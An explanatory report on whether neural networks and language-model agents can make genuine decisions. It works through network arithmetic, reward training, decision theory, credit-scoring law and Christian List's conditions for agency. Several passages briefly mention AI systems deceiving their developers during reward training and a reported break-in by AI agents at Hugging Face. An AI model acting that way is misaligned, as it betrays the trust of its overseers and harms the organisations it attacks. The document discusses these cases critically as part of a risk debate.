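# Whether machine-learning systems can make genuine decisions, and what follows for near-term AI risk

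## The claim and the systems it describes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines for tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. Most of its prominent products today are neural networks, programs that do very large amounts of simple arithmetic. Their behaviour comes from training on data and only indirectly from rules that a programmer wrote. The best known are language models, which assign a probability to each possible next piece of text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies now connect these models to tools, so that their output can run code, send messages or move money. People now publicly disagree about whether such systems could do serious harm without any human intending it, and part of that disagreement depends on the philosophical question of whether a machine of this kind can decide anything at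 all.

One answer runs in three steps:

1. Present AI systems only recognise patterns and optimise matrices, which are grids of numbers.
2. Recognising patterns and optimising matrices is not deciding.
3. So these systems pose no serious danger soon.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its first step, which sounds like inside knowledge. People who build the systems know that they contain only arithmetic, which can make it seem that anyone who fears them got the idea from films.

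### Who holds this view

A Finnish data scientist described the outlook from within in a 2022 essay. She had a master's degree in computer science with a focus on machine learning and five years of experience in the field, and she specialised in language processing. When she was a student, warnings about dangerous AI mostly amused her. She thought the people who worried had not understood that it was "just statistics and programming", and that the real dangers were biased data, military misuse, surveillance and lost jobs. Later, on a course about AI safety, she balked at the vocabulary. The course material described a system trained by reward as "deceiving" its developers, where she saw human evaluators who were bad at labelling images. She wrote that such systems might seem to be tricking you if you really perceive them as agents, which she plainly did not.

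Her conclusion was more cautious than the third step. She thought it would be stupid to feel certain that AI could not be dangerous, and she would not have boarded a spaceship controlled by a machine-learning system. But the feared systems still seemed to her many breakthroughs away from any method she knew.

The steps tend to appear separately in print. The blog post *Bad Criticism of LLMs (not AI)* (2026) states the first, describing current AI as "a variety of pattern recognition systems". The preprint *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) also states it, describing present AI as nothing but statistical models on data. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in 2023, calling AI "math – code – computers" and the idea that it will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" (quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023).

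*AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, an unsigned column on TechCentral.ie, comes closest to making the whole argument. It appeared after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that the technology could kill everyone. The columnist replies that "AI cannot decide anything as it lacks a mind" and that any plausible catastrophe would be the work of humans, "not overheating GPUs adding up ones and zeros" (GPUs are the chips that do the arithmetic). The columnist attributes the recent break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to poor security and a simulation of thought that copied hacker games, but still concedes that some system in some laboratory might be an existential threat.

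Other writers reach a similar conclusion with different arguments. An author interviewed by Digital Trends argued that a machine without a will cannot have an evil will, and that without an evil will there is nothing to fear. Dominik Schlienger reasons that computers run algorithms and so cannot become autonomous thinkers, according to the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) applies the idea to known faults of language models, such as confident falsehoods and flattery, and classes them as ordinary statistical artefacts with no strategic awareness behind them. Heylighen gives the most developed version in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), arguing that language models have no goals of their own and therefore no motive to harm anyone. He also credits them with "remarkable intelligence", so his case does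 not rest on the first step.

Some of the support for the claim is weaker than it looks. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, a 2026 Los Angeles Times commentary, argues that supposedly rogue bots remain under their handlers' control. It cites Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who complains that the field has always been full of misleading human metaphors such as "thinking" and "understanding". Her complaint is a good reason to be careful with the word "decide", but it has no bearing on how much damage a system can do.

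For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) wrote to 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics. Of those who responded, 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. The response rate was only 10%, so these shares are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, as the three-step argument would lead one to expect. Yet 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about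 catastrophic risks, so a good many must hold some of these sceptical views while still thinking that concern is warranted.

Both camps assume that the danger depends on whether AI can decide, but the alarmed side often starts from the premise that it can. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told his audience at Davos in 2026, as reported in Ynet's Hebrew column *כדאי להיות נחמד ל-AI*, that a knife does not decide whether to cut a salad or murder someone, whereas AI can decide for itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps the reasons people give in the debate, records two speakers reasoning that because AI can make decisions independently, humans lose their agency, and that this creates an existential threat.

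That assumption is open to challenge, and one can accept the second step without it. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) criticises the dismissive argument that these systems are "simple statistical processors" and that the only real problem is people taking them at face value. The paper argues that this view overlooks the systems' real capacity, both as a risk and as a benefit. It still concludes, on philosophical grounds, that language models are not autonomous agents.

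### What happens when a network runs

The first step of the argument describes how these systems work, so its accuracy can be checked. A neural network works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through many layers, each of which multiplies them by matrices. The entries in these matrices, called weights, are set automatically during training, and a large language model has billions of them.

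SoylentNews' *Is Matrix Multiplication Ugly?* explains that each number in a matrix product is a sum of terms, each of which is one entry of the first matrix times one entry of the second. A network that only multiplied matrices would be weak, however many layers it had, because any series of matrix multiplications is equivalent to a single one. For example, multiplying by B and then by A is the same as multiplying once by AB.

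A non-linear step between the products prevents the collapse. A common one replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a network might be given two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and have to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. No matrix product can do this, because if (1, 0) and (0, 1) each give 1, then (1, 1) has to give 2. But if *r* is the step that turns negatives into zero, the formula *r*(*x* + *y*) − 2*r*(*x* + *y* − 1) gives 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2 − 2 = 0 for (1, 1). With many such steps, the output can depend on elaborate conditions in the input. "Matrix multiplication" is therefore an incomplete description even of the arithmetic.

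Current language models, called transformers, add a mechanism called attention. At each position in the text, the network calculates how much information to bring in from each earlier position. These amounts depend on the text itself, so when the network processes a word near the end of a contract, it can use a definition from ten pages earlier.

The last layer turns the final vector into probabilities. Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refund requests, and the final vector for one request is (1, 2). Only three tokens are available, "approve", "refuse" and "ask" (ask the customer for more information). Each token has its own row of weights in the final matrix. The row for "approve" is (1, 0.5), so its score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0. The network calculates the other two scores in the same way. To get probabilities, it raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score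 and divides each result by the total, a procedure called softmax.

| Token | Row of weights | Score | *e* to the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | (1, 0.5) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| refuse | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| ask | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

If a different request produces the state (1, −2), the same weights give scores of 0, −1 and 0.1, and "ask" becomes the most probable token, at about 0.45.

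The network has now done its part, but no token has been chosen. A short piece of ordinary code chooses one, usually by sampling. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "approve" if the number falls below 0.66, "refuse" if it falls between 0.66 and 0.90, and "ask" otherwise. It then appends the chosen token to the text, and the calculation starts again for the next one. Operators can make the probabilities more or less even by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "approve" in the table rises to 0.86.

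### Where the optimisation takes place

The phrase "matrix optimisation" conflates running a network with training it. In the refund calculation, the network multiplied, added and normalised numbers, and its weights stayed fixed. Optimisation happens during training, when a separate program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error.

For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next in the training text. If that token was "refuse", to which the network gave a probability of 0.24, the loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. If the network had given it a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

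In the last layer, the rule is simple enough to apply by hand. For each token, training subtracts a target from the token's probability. The target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others. Training then multiplies the difference by the internal state and by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the token's row of weights. The row for "refuse" moves from (0, 0.5) to about (0.08, 0.65), and the row for "approve" falls from (1, 0.5) to about (0.93, 0.37). For the same state, the probability of "refuse" rises from 0.24 to 0.38. Training repeats this over an enormous number of examples and carries the correction back through all the earlier layers.

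Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. As Heylighen points out, a language model does not learn from the prompts it receives; at most, the system adds the prompt and the reply to a record that feeds into later answers. An optimiser produced the network, but this does not show whether the network optimises anything when it runs. Training rewards whatever computation lowers the loss, and finding out whether that computation includes something like planning requires experiments on trained networks.

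The same distinction counts against one of Schlienger's points. He says in the University of the Arts Helsinki summary that a person wrote every line of software. That is true of the training program and the code that samples tokens, but no one wrote the billions of weights on which the system's behaviour mostly depends.

### From text predictor to agent

Developers build a current system in stages, and "probabilistic" means something different at each of them.

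Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the network's knowledge. The network learns to predict missing or subsequent words in billions of human-written texts, by the kind of procedure just described. At this stage its output is a prediction in the plain sense, an estimate of how probable each continuation is given the text so far. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of ChatGPT continuing the prompt "Elephants don't play" with "chess". In their account, the model produces the text one would expect from its training data. That is about right for a network that has only been pretrained. Such a network is awkward to use, since it may well continue a question with more questions, as a page of exam problems would.

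In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the network produces whole responses, which are scored, and training makes higher-scoring responses more probable. The network's probabilities therefore come to depend on these scores. The scores may come from human raters, another model trained to imitate them, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Heylighen explains that reinforcement learning cannot replace pretraining because teaching a network all its facts and grammar through human verdicts on single responses would take far too many verdicts.

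Suppose the refund model, with its original weights, draws "ask", which had a probability of only 0.10, and a rater gives this response a reward of 1. A basic form of reinforcement learning treats the chosen act as the target and scales the correction by the reward. With the same step size as before, the probability of "ask" rises to 0.18. This update uses no text in which "ask" came next, so the new figure no longer estimates what a person would have written. It measures the model's tendency to choose "ask", which grew because that choice was rewarded. Researchers call a network in this role a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each act in each situation. In practice, developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained network, so the finished model retains a good deal of the text predictor. Still, "it only predicts the next word" describes the format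 of the model's output better than it describes the training that shaped it. The random draw also matters here, because a response that the sampler never draws cannot be rewarded.

The last stage doesn't have to change the weights. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The developer writes a program that gives the model a task and a list of available commands, such as searching a database, running code or issuing a payment. If the model's output contains a command in the agreed format, the program carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again with the longer record as input. This continues until the model outputs a signal that it has finished or the program reaches a limit. In the refund example, when the model outputs "approve", the program reads the word and sends the money.

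The loop also supplies the memory that the TechCentral.ie columnist finds missing. The columnist is right that a running model does not store new experience in its weights, but its record of the task can hold the commands it has issued and the errors that came back, which affect its next output. An agent whose first payment fails can read the error message and try another way to pay.

Chance enters here through the sampling of each token and through a world that may not respond as expected. Small chances of error add up over a long run. If a task takes 100 steps and each has an independent 0.99 probability of going as intended, the probability that the whole task goes as intended is only about 0.37. Real agents do better or worse than this because they sometimes repair their mistakes and sometimes build on them.

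An operator can remove the deliberate randomness by setting the sampler to always take the highest-scoring token. The refund system will then approve every request that leads to the state (1, 2). The network still calculates the same probabilities, but now only their order affects who gets a refund.

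## Prediction and decision

The second step of the argument, that recognising patterns is not deciding, depends on what a decision is. Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics and statistics, defines a decision exactly, and prediction is one of several parts of that definition.

### What a decision problem contains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a decision problem in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the things a person can do, states are facts outside her control that affect what happens, and outcomes are what results from each combination of act and state. For someone planning a long walk, the acts are taking an umbrella or leaving it at home, and the states are rain or no rain. The outcomes are getting wet, staying dry but having to carry an umbrella, and staying dry without one.

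Each outcome has a utility, a number for how strongly she prefers it, and a probability that depends on the act. The expected utility of an act *A* is the average of the utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

EU(*A*) = Σ P*ₐ*(*o*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over all outcomes *o*, and P*ₐ*(*o*) is the probability of *o* if she does *A*. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

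Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella assigns a utility of 0 to getting wet, 5 to staying dry with the umbrella, and 10 to staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The forecast and her ranking of the outcomes are the same in both cases, but the better choice changes because the differences between the utilities have changed.

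Expected utility is a theory of how people should choose, though they often choose differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, calls it the prevailing view but lists four major challenges: infinite value, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. None of these threatens the distinction between predicting and deciding, because a theory that didn't rank outcomes at all would leave a person with a forecast but no basis for choosing.

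The economist Avi Goldfarb and two colleagues write that "a prediction is not a decision" in their book *Prediction Machines*, from which the accountancy body ICAEW published an extract in 2018. They use "judgement" to mean determining how good or bad each result would be, and they argue that cheap machine prediction makes human judgement more valuable. They also say that judgement and action remain, for now, firmly with humans, but they were describing the division of labour in 2018. Once someone has written the payoffs into a program, the program can weigh them, and if it also has access to a payment system, it can act.

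### One prediction, two different acts

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, estimates from a scan that a patient has a 20% chance of having a tumour. The doctor can order a biopsy or wait. A missed tumour is assigned a loss of 100, a needless biopsy a loss of 10, and the right choice in either case a loss of 0. Losses are utilities with the sign reversed, so the best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss.

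| Act | Tumour (0.2) | No tumour (0.8) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Biopsy | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The biopsy has the lower expected harm. For a frail patient who might not recover well from the procedure, the harm of a needless biopsy could be 40. Its expected harm is then 0.8 × 40 = 32, while that of waiting is still 20, so the doctor should wait, even though the classifier's output was 20% in both cases.

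If *p* is the probability of a tumour, the biopsy has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*) × (harm of a needless biopsy) is less than *p* × (harm of a missed tumour), which happens when *p* exceeds the harm of a needless biopsy divided by the sum of the two harms. The threshold is 10/110, or about 9%, for the first patient, and 40/140, or about 29%, for the frail one. At a risk of 20%, the biopsy therefore has the lower expected harm only for the first patient.

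Doctors can also work backwards from a risk threshold to the relative harms it implies. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain that a doctor who orders a prostate biopsy at any risk above 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A patient with school-age children may want a lower threshold, and an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures a higher one. They note that without a threshold, a doctor given a predicted risk of 40% can't judge whether that is high enough to justify a biopsy.

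Changing the threshold can change outcomes even when the model stays the same. The prostate study *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* compared a prediction model with a fixed cut-off on an older marker in about 260 patients. At a threshold of 25%, using the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional significant cancers. At 30%, it avoided 65 biopsies and missed six more cancers. More accurate probabilities could not settle whether avoiding 21 more biopsies is worth missing six cancers.

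Engineers build the same separation into their tools. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, divides classification into a statistical problem (estimating probabilities) and a decision problem (acting on them). By default, the library labels a case positive when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, which by the formula above treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. The manual also describes an insurance company's classifier whose best cut-off was around 0.02. If the cost of each kind of error is fixed, this cut-off treats a missed case as about 49 times worse than a false alarm.

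The best act may differ from the one that would be best in the most probable state. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing an honest one loses it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. If the chance of fraud is 5%, approving a $100 payment has an expected loss of $3.10 and refusing it has an expected loss of $18, so the bank should approve. For a $1,000 payment with the same chance of fraud, the expected loss from approval rises to $31 while the expected loss from refusal stays at $18, so the bank should refuse even though the payment is 95% likely to be honest.

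A prediction can also leave out how an action would change the outcome. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack exceeds 10%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A patient's predicted risk of a heart attack doesn't indicate which of these drugs is available.

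### Who decides when a designer sets the threshold

A natural reply is that the human who chose the costs made the decision, and the machine only calculated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used a version of this defence in court. It sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, whose score was 85.96%. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

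European data-protection law gives people special rights against decisions based solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the credit agency SCHUFA made such a decision when it scored a loan applicant, or whether only the bank did. The court held that producing the score is itself a decision if the score plays a determining role in granting credit. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

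Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out the awkward consequence that the same score could be a decision at a bank that automatically refuses everyone below a cut-off, but not at a bank that treats it as one factor among many. The law may also change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects to a European Commission proposal to replace the general ban on automated decisions with looser rules.

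The ruling interprets a law meant to protect people, so it cannot settle the philosophical question of what a decision is, but it does point to a gap in the reply about designers. Suppose a hospital committee sets a biopsy threshold of 9% in January, and in June the software books a biopsy for a patient no committee member has heard of. The committee chose the rule and is responsible for it, but nobody on the committee chose a biopsy for this patient. The software did that by applying the rule to her scan. If the rule were simple, the committee could have worked out in advance what would happen to any patient they described, but they could not have done so for a network whose weights nobody wrote.

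### Action values

*Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rehn, 2021) describes choice in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. At each moment an agent observes a situation *s*, performs an act *a* that its policy selects, and receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect from doing *a* in *s* and following the best policy afterwards. An agent with good estimates of these values can choose the act with the highest one. Because *Q* includes later rewards, a chess move that gives up a queen can have a high value if it leads to a win.

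When losses count as negative rewards, a biopsy for the first patient has an action value of −8 and waiting has a value of −20. Each value combines a probability with a loss, and an agent can arrive at these values in two ways.

A model-free agent learns by trial and error. Each time it waits in a simulator, the result is −100 or 0, and it moves its stored value for waiting a small step towards that result. After many simulated patients, the stored value settles around −20. The agent does not store the 20% or the 100 anywhere. A model-based agent has a world model, an internal representation it can use to work out what would follow from an act. It runs the model forward for each act, compares the predicted results and picks the act with the better one. As Rehn notes, this lets it search for a good sequence of acts without performing any of them.

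The two kinds of agent can behave identically for years and then act differently when something changes. If the penalty for a needless biopsy rises from 10 to 40, a model-based agent that receives the new figure recalculates, gets −32 for the biopsy and −20 for waiting, and waits with the next patient. The model-free agent still has −8 stored for the biopsy, so it continues to order them. If each result moves the stored value a tenth of the way toward that result, the value takes about seven more biopsies, on average, to fall below −20, and if training has already ended, it never changes.

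In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) accept that a trained model-free agent only looks up its act, but argue that it can still act intentionally. They use a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff: someone intends a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition does not mention planning, and people often act intentionally out of habit. This is a fair point about the word "intend", but the required belief is harder to find in the agent. A stored value of −8 records how well biopsies have turned out, but not what they lead to.

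The distinction is also less clear than the two labels suggest. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) write that their field has no standard mathematical model of an agent and has trouble defining "model-based" and "model-free" precisely. They also question the assumption that every goal amounts to maximising a reward. That assumption holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms, one of which requires any two outcomes to be comparable, even a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Classifying a system by how it responds when penalties or consequences change is therefore safer than classifying it by the name of its training method.

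### From predicting tokens to choosing them

For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the act is the next token, and the policy is the list of probabilities that the network computes. In the refund example, reward training turned these probabilities from estimates of what a person would write into tendencies to choose. A full response has many tokens but gets a single score, which the training program compares with the usual score for such responses. If the response scored higher than usual, the program makes each of its tokens more probable in the place where it occurred, and if it scored lower, less probable.

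This method is crude because a hundred tokens share one score, so irrelevant tokens gain probability along with the ones that raised the score. But irrelevant tokens appear in both good and bad responses, so over many responses their gains and losses roughly cancel.

Pretraining and reward training also push a network toward different results. Suppose that human clerks who handle a certain kind of refund request approve 66% of them, refuse 24%, and ask for more information in 10%. A network trained to predict the clerks reaches its lowest average loss when its probabilities are exactly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Suppose instead that a rater scores the network's responses, giving 0.2 for approving, 0.5 for refusing and 1 for asking. With the clerks' frequencies, the average reward is 0.66 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.35. Moving probability to "ask" raises the average, which reaches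 its maximum of 1 when the network always asks.

The penalty for drifting from the pretrained network keeps it from going that far. Under a common form of the penalty, the best policy's probabilities are the original ones, each multiplied by *e*^(reward / penalty weight), then rescaled to add up to 1. With a weight of 0.25, the probability of "ask" is 0.63, a compromise between imitating the clerks and scoring well.

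Training a language model with rewards does not guarantee that it compares outcomes when it runs. The finished network could be using something like the model-free agent's stored values, or it could have learned to represent what its words will lead to because doing so earned higher scores.

When a program carries out the model's tokens as commands, the standard for judging them changes. "Approve" is correct as a forecast if a clerk would have approved, but as a command it sends a customer €80, and whether that was right depends on what the customer was owed. The model's output now also affects its later input, since the next account balance in its record reflects the payment it triggered, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather.

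This change does not require reward training. A network that has only been pretrained would also choose between payments if someone connected its tokens to the payment system, just as a bank's automatic cut-off turned SCHUFA's scores into refusals. Reward training affects which payments the network tends to choose.

### Three senses of "decision"

Philosophers and engineers have no agreed scale for these differences. The following three definitions are specific to this report, and other writers make the distinctions differently.

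- **Selection** is a process that turns a situation into one of several available acts.
- A **goal-directed decision** is a selection that depends on represented outcomes and a ranking of them, and that would change if either changed.
- An **autonomous decision** is a goal-directed decision whose goals are the system's own.

Selection is a weak criterion for a decision, but some writers would require nothing more. The Alignment Forum's *Decision theory* holds that every action, even doing nothing, is at least implicitly a decision under uncertainty.

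The definition of a goal-directed decision includes the word "represented" because acts that merely look like the pursuit of a goal are not enough. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains that rational choosers need only act as if they maximise expected utility, without calculating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that probabilities and utilities fitted to someone's choices need not be that person's actual beliefs and desires. With enough ingenuity, an observer could fit utilities to a falling stone. For a decision to be goal-directed, changing the represented outcomes or their ranking must change the act.

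A thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, so it selects between actions. Turning the dial changes what it does, and one could call the dial setting a crude goal. But the thermostat does not make goal-directed decisions, because it has no representation of the effects of its actions. If an electrician miswires the system so that the "on" signal starts the air conditioning, the thermostat will keep sending that signal as the room gets colder.

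A spam filter that only assigns each message a probability of being spam is predicting. If it also moves every message above 0.9 to the junk folder, it is selecting. That threshold implies that losing a real message is nine times worse than reading an advertisement, although the filter stores only the number 0.9. A programmer could instead give the filter a table rating how bad each result would be, with losing a job offer far worse than losing a newsletter, and have it calculate the expected loss from each act for each message. This version meets the definition of a goal-directed decision, because editing the table changes what it does, but it would still be a short and harmless program. Being goal-directed in this sense takes very little intelligence, and the danger of such a system depends on which acts are available to it and how well it predicts their results.

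A traditional chess engine is a clearer case of decision-making. It has an exact model of the game, searches through possible moves and replies, and scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the same search will find ways to lose. If a programmer forbids castling in the model, the engine will stop relying on castling. The engine's choices are goal-directed decisions, and they come from ordinary arithmetic on a chip. It is less clear whether they are autonomous, because programmers gave the engine its goal and it cannot question or replace that goal.

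The last case is a language-model agent asked to book a train from Paris to Lyon that arrives before noon and costs less than €80. It selects repeatedly as it searches timetables, compares fares and pays. If the operator announces that the 8 o'clock train will arrive two hours late, a competent agent books an earlier one. If the traveller writes that price matters more than speed, it books a slower and cheaper train. In these examples, the agent responds to a change in the outcomes and to a change in their ranking, which is what the definition requires of its behaviour.

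A sceptic can answer that the training text is full of people who rebook after a delay, so the model may be reproducing that pattern without representing any arrival. But the agent's written record includes the possible arrivals and the traveller's priorities, so the system as a whole represents them in some form. It is unclear whether the network uses that information to compare results or only continues the text in a familiar way. Unusual tasks test this better than routine bookings because there is no familiar pattern to follow. Experiments that interfere with the network directly are also a better test. As for autonomy, the goal of reaching Lyon belongs to the traveller. The agent may add smaller goals, such as opening an account with the railway, but these also serve the traveller's goal.

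The second step of the argument is correct about a program that only classifies. A program that outputs "20%" and stops has not chosen anything, and a person or another program has to supply the possible actions and how bad each outcome would be. The step is wrong about a filter that moves messages if deciding means selecting, and it is wrong about the chess engine even if deciding means comparing outcomes. Anyone who still denies that such systems decide needs a further premise, such as that arithmetic can never be a choice, or that a system chooses only when the goal is its own.

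## Whether matrix arithmetic rules out choice

The belief that arithmetic can never amount to a choice usually rests on an argument from mechanism, meaning an argument from how a system works inside:

1. A language model is nothing but matrix arithmetic.
2. Nothing that is only matrix arithmetic decides.
3. So a language model does not decide.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows however well the model performs. A model could book trains flawlessly for years without giving a defender of this argument reason to change their mind. Anyone who disagrees has to dispute one of the premises.

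### What "only matrix arithmetic" leaves out

Taken literally, the first premise is false, because a network also has non-linear steps that keep its layers from collapsing into a single matrix. Those steps matter for decisions because expected utility multiplies a probability by a utility, and a purely linear network cannot multiply two of its inputs. Given a probability *p* and a utility *u*, it can only output *ap* + *bu* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed. To equal *pu*, this must be 0 whenever *p* is 0, whatever *u* is, so *b* and *c* must be 0. It must also be 0 whenever *u* is 0, so *a* must be 0, and the network then outputs 0 for every input. A linear network therefore can't weight how bad a disaster would be by how likely it is.

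One non-linear step is enough to reproduce the product of *p* and *u* when *p* is either 0 or 1. If *r* is the step that turns negatives into zero and *u* lies between 0 and 10, then *r*(*u* − 10(1 − *p*)) equals *u* when *p* is 1 and 0 when *p* is 0. A network can approximate the product for probabilities in between by combining more such steps. Attention also multiplies together numbers that the network has computed from the text.

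A defender of the argument can widen the premise to "nothing but arithmetic", which covers the non-linear steps, the sampler and the program that runs the agent's loop. The wider premise is true, but it is equally true of a chess engine and every other program, so the argument now depends on the second premise.

### From parts to whole

The usual reason for the second premise is that no single multiplication decides anything. That is correct, but it doesn't follow that a system of multiplications decides nothing. A chess program plays chess even though no single instruction in it does.

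The same reasoning would rule out human decisions. Roughly, a neuron adds up incoming signals and fires if the total is high enough, and no single neuron makes decisions. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called each human cell "a mindless mechanism" and people "made of mindless robots and nothing else". List concludes that if humans can have free will despite being built from mindless parts, then mechanical parts alone cannot rule it out for a machine.

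The comparison defeats the second premise as it stands, but it gives no reason to think that any particular network makes decisions, since stones also consist of mindless parts and decide nothing.

A defender might answer that brains have something extra, such as consciousness, a body to keep alive or goals of their own, and some theories of agency do require one of these. In that case, a computer that had the required feature would make decisions even though it runs on arithmetic. Other defenders might accept that people never choose freely either, as free-will sceptics hold, because the laws of nature settle everything they do. This is consistent, but it no longer separates machines from people. It also means that people have started wars without choosing freely, so a lack of free choice does not prevent serious harm.

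A more careful version of the argument is that the arithmetic already explains every output, so there is nothing left for a decision to explain. An engineer who has the weights, the text and the random numbers can calculate exactly what the model will output without using the word "choose". This version doesn't assume that a system can't choose just because its parts can't.

### Christian List's three conditions

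List has an answer to the engineer. His subject is free will, which sounds grander than decision, but he defines it modestly, as the capacity a judge looks for when distinguishing a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. The judge does not ask whether the defendant could have broken the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed her character. On List's account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

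- Intentional agency: it can act in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs and desires are the difference-making causes of its actions.

For List, a belief is a representation of what things are like, and a desire is a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. A system that meets his conditions therefore makes goal-directed decisions in the sense defined earlier, because its actions depend on what it represents and how it ranks the results.

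List adapts a method of Dennett's to find out whether a system has intentional agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) explains that Dennett distinguished three stances. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer predicts its behaviour from the currents in its chips. Someone who takes the design stance predicts that it will save the game when she presses a button, because its makers built it to do that. Someone who takes the intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires to it, and predicts that it will move its queen because it wants to win and has noticed a threat. The intentional stance is by far the quickest way to predict chess moves.

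Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer, so he treats the success of the stance as evidence of agency rather than as its definition. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that its owner can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to drive. Physicists likewise take the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence that gravity is real.

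List derives alternative possibilities from the same kind of explanation. Political scientists who explain a vote assume that the voter had several parties to choose from and picked one by considering them in light of her preferences. The explanation would make no sense if she had no options. People also explain machines by asking why they did one thing rather than another, for example why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. Dennett sometimes held that a free agent needs no alternatives. His example was Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, but who in Dennett's view still acted freely. List replies that Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

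Causal control is the condition that answers the engineer. A state is a difference-making cause of an act if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the system were not in that state, it would not perform the act.
2. If the system were in that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the act.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would not raise it without the intention to vote "yes", and with that intention he would also raise it in other similar circumstances.

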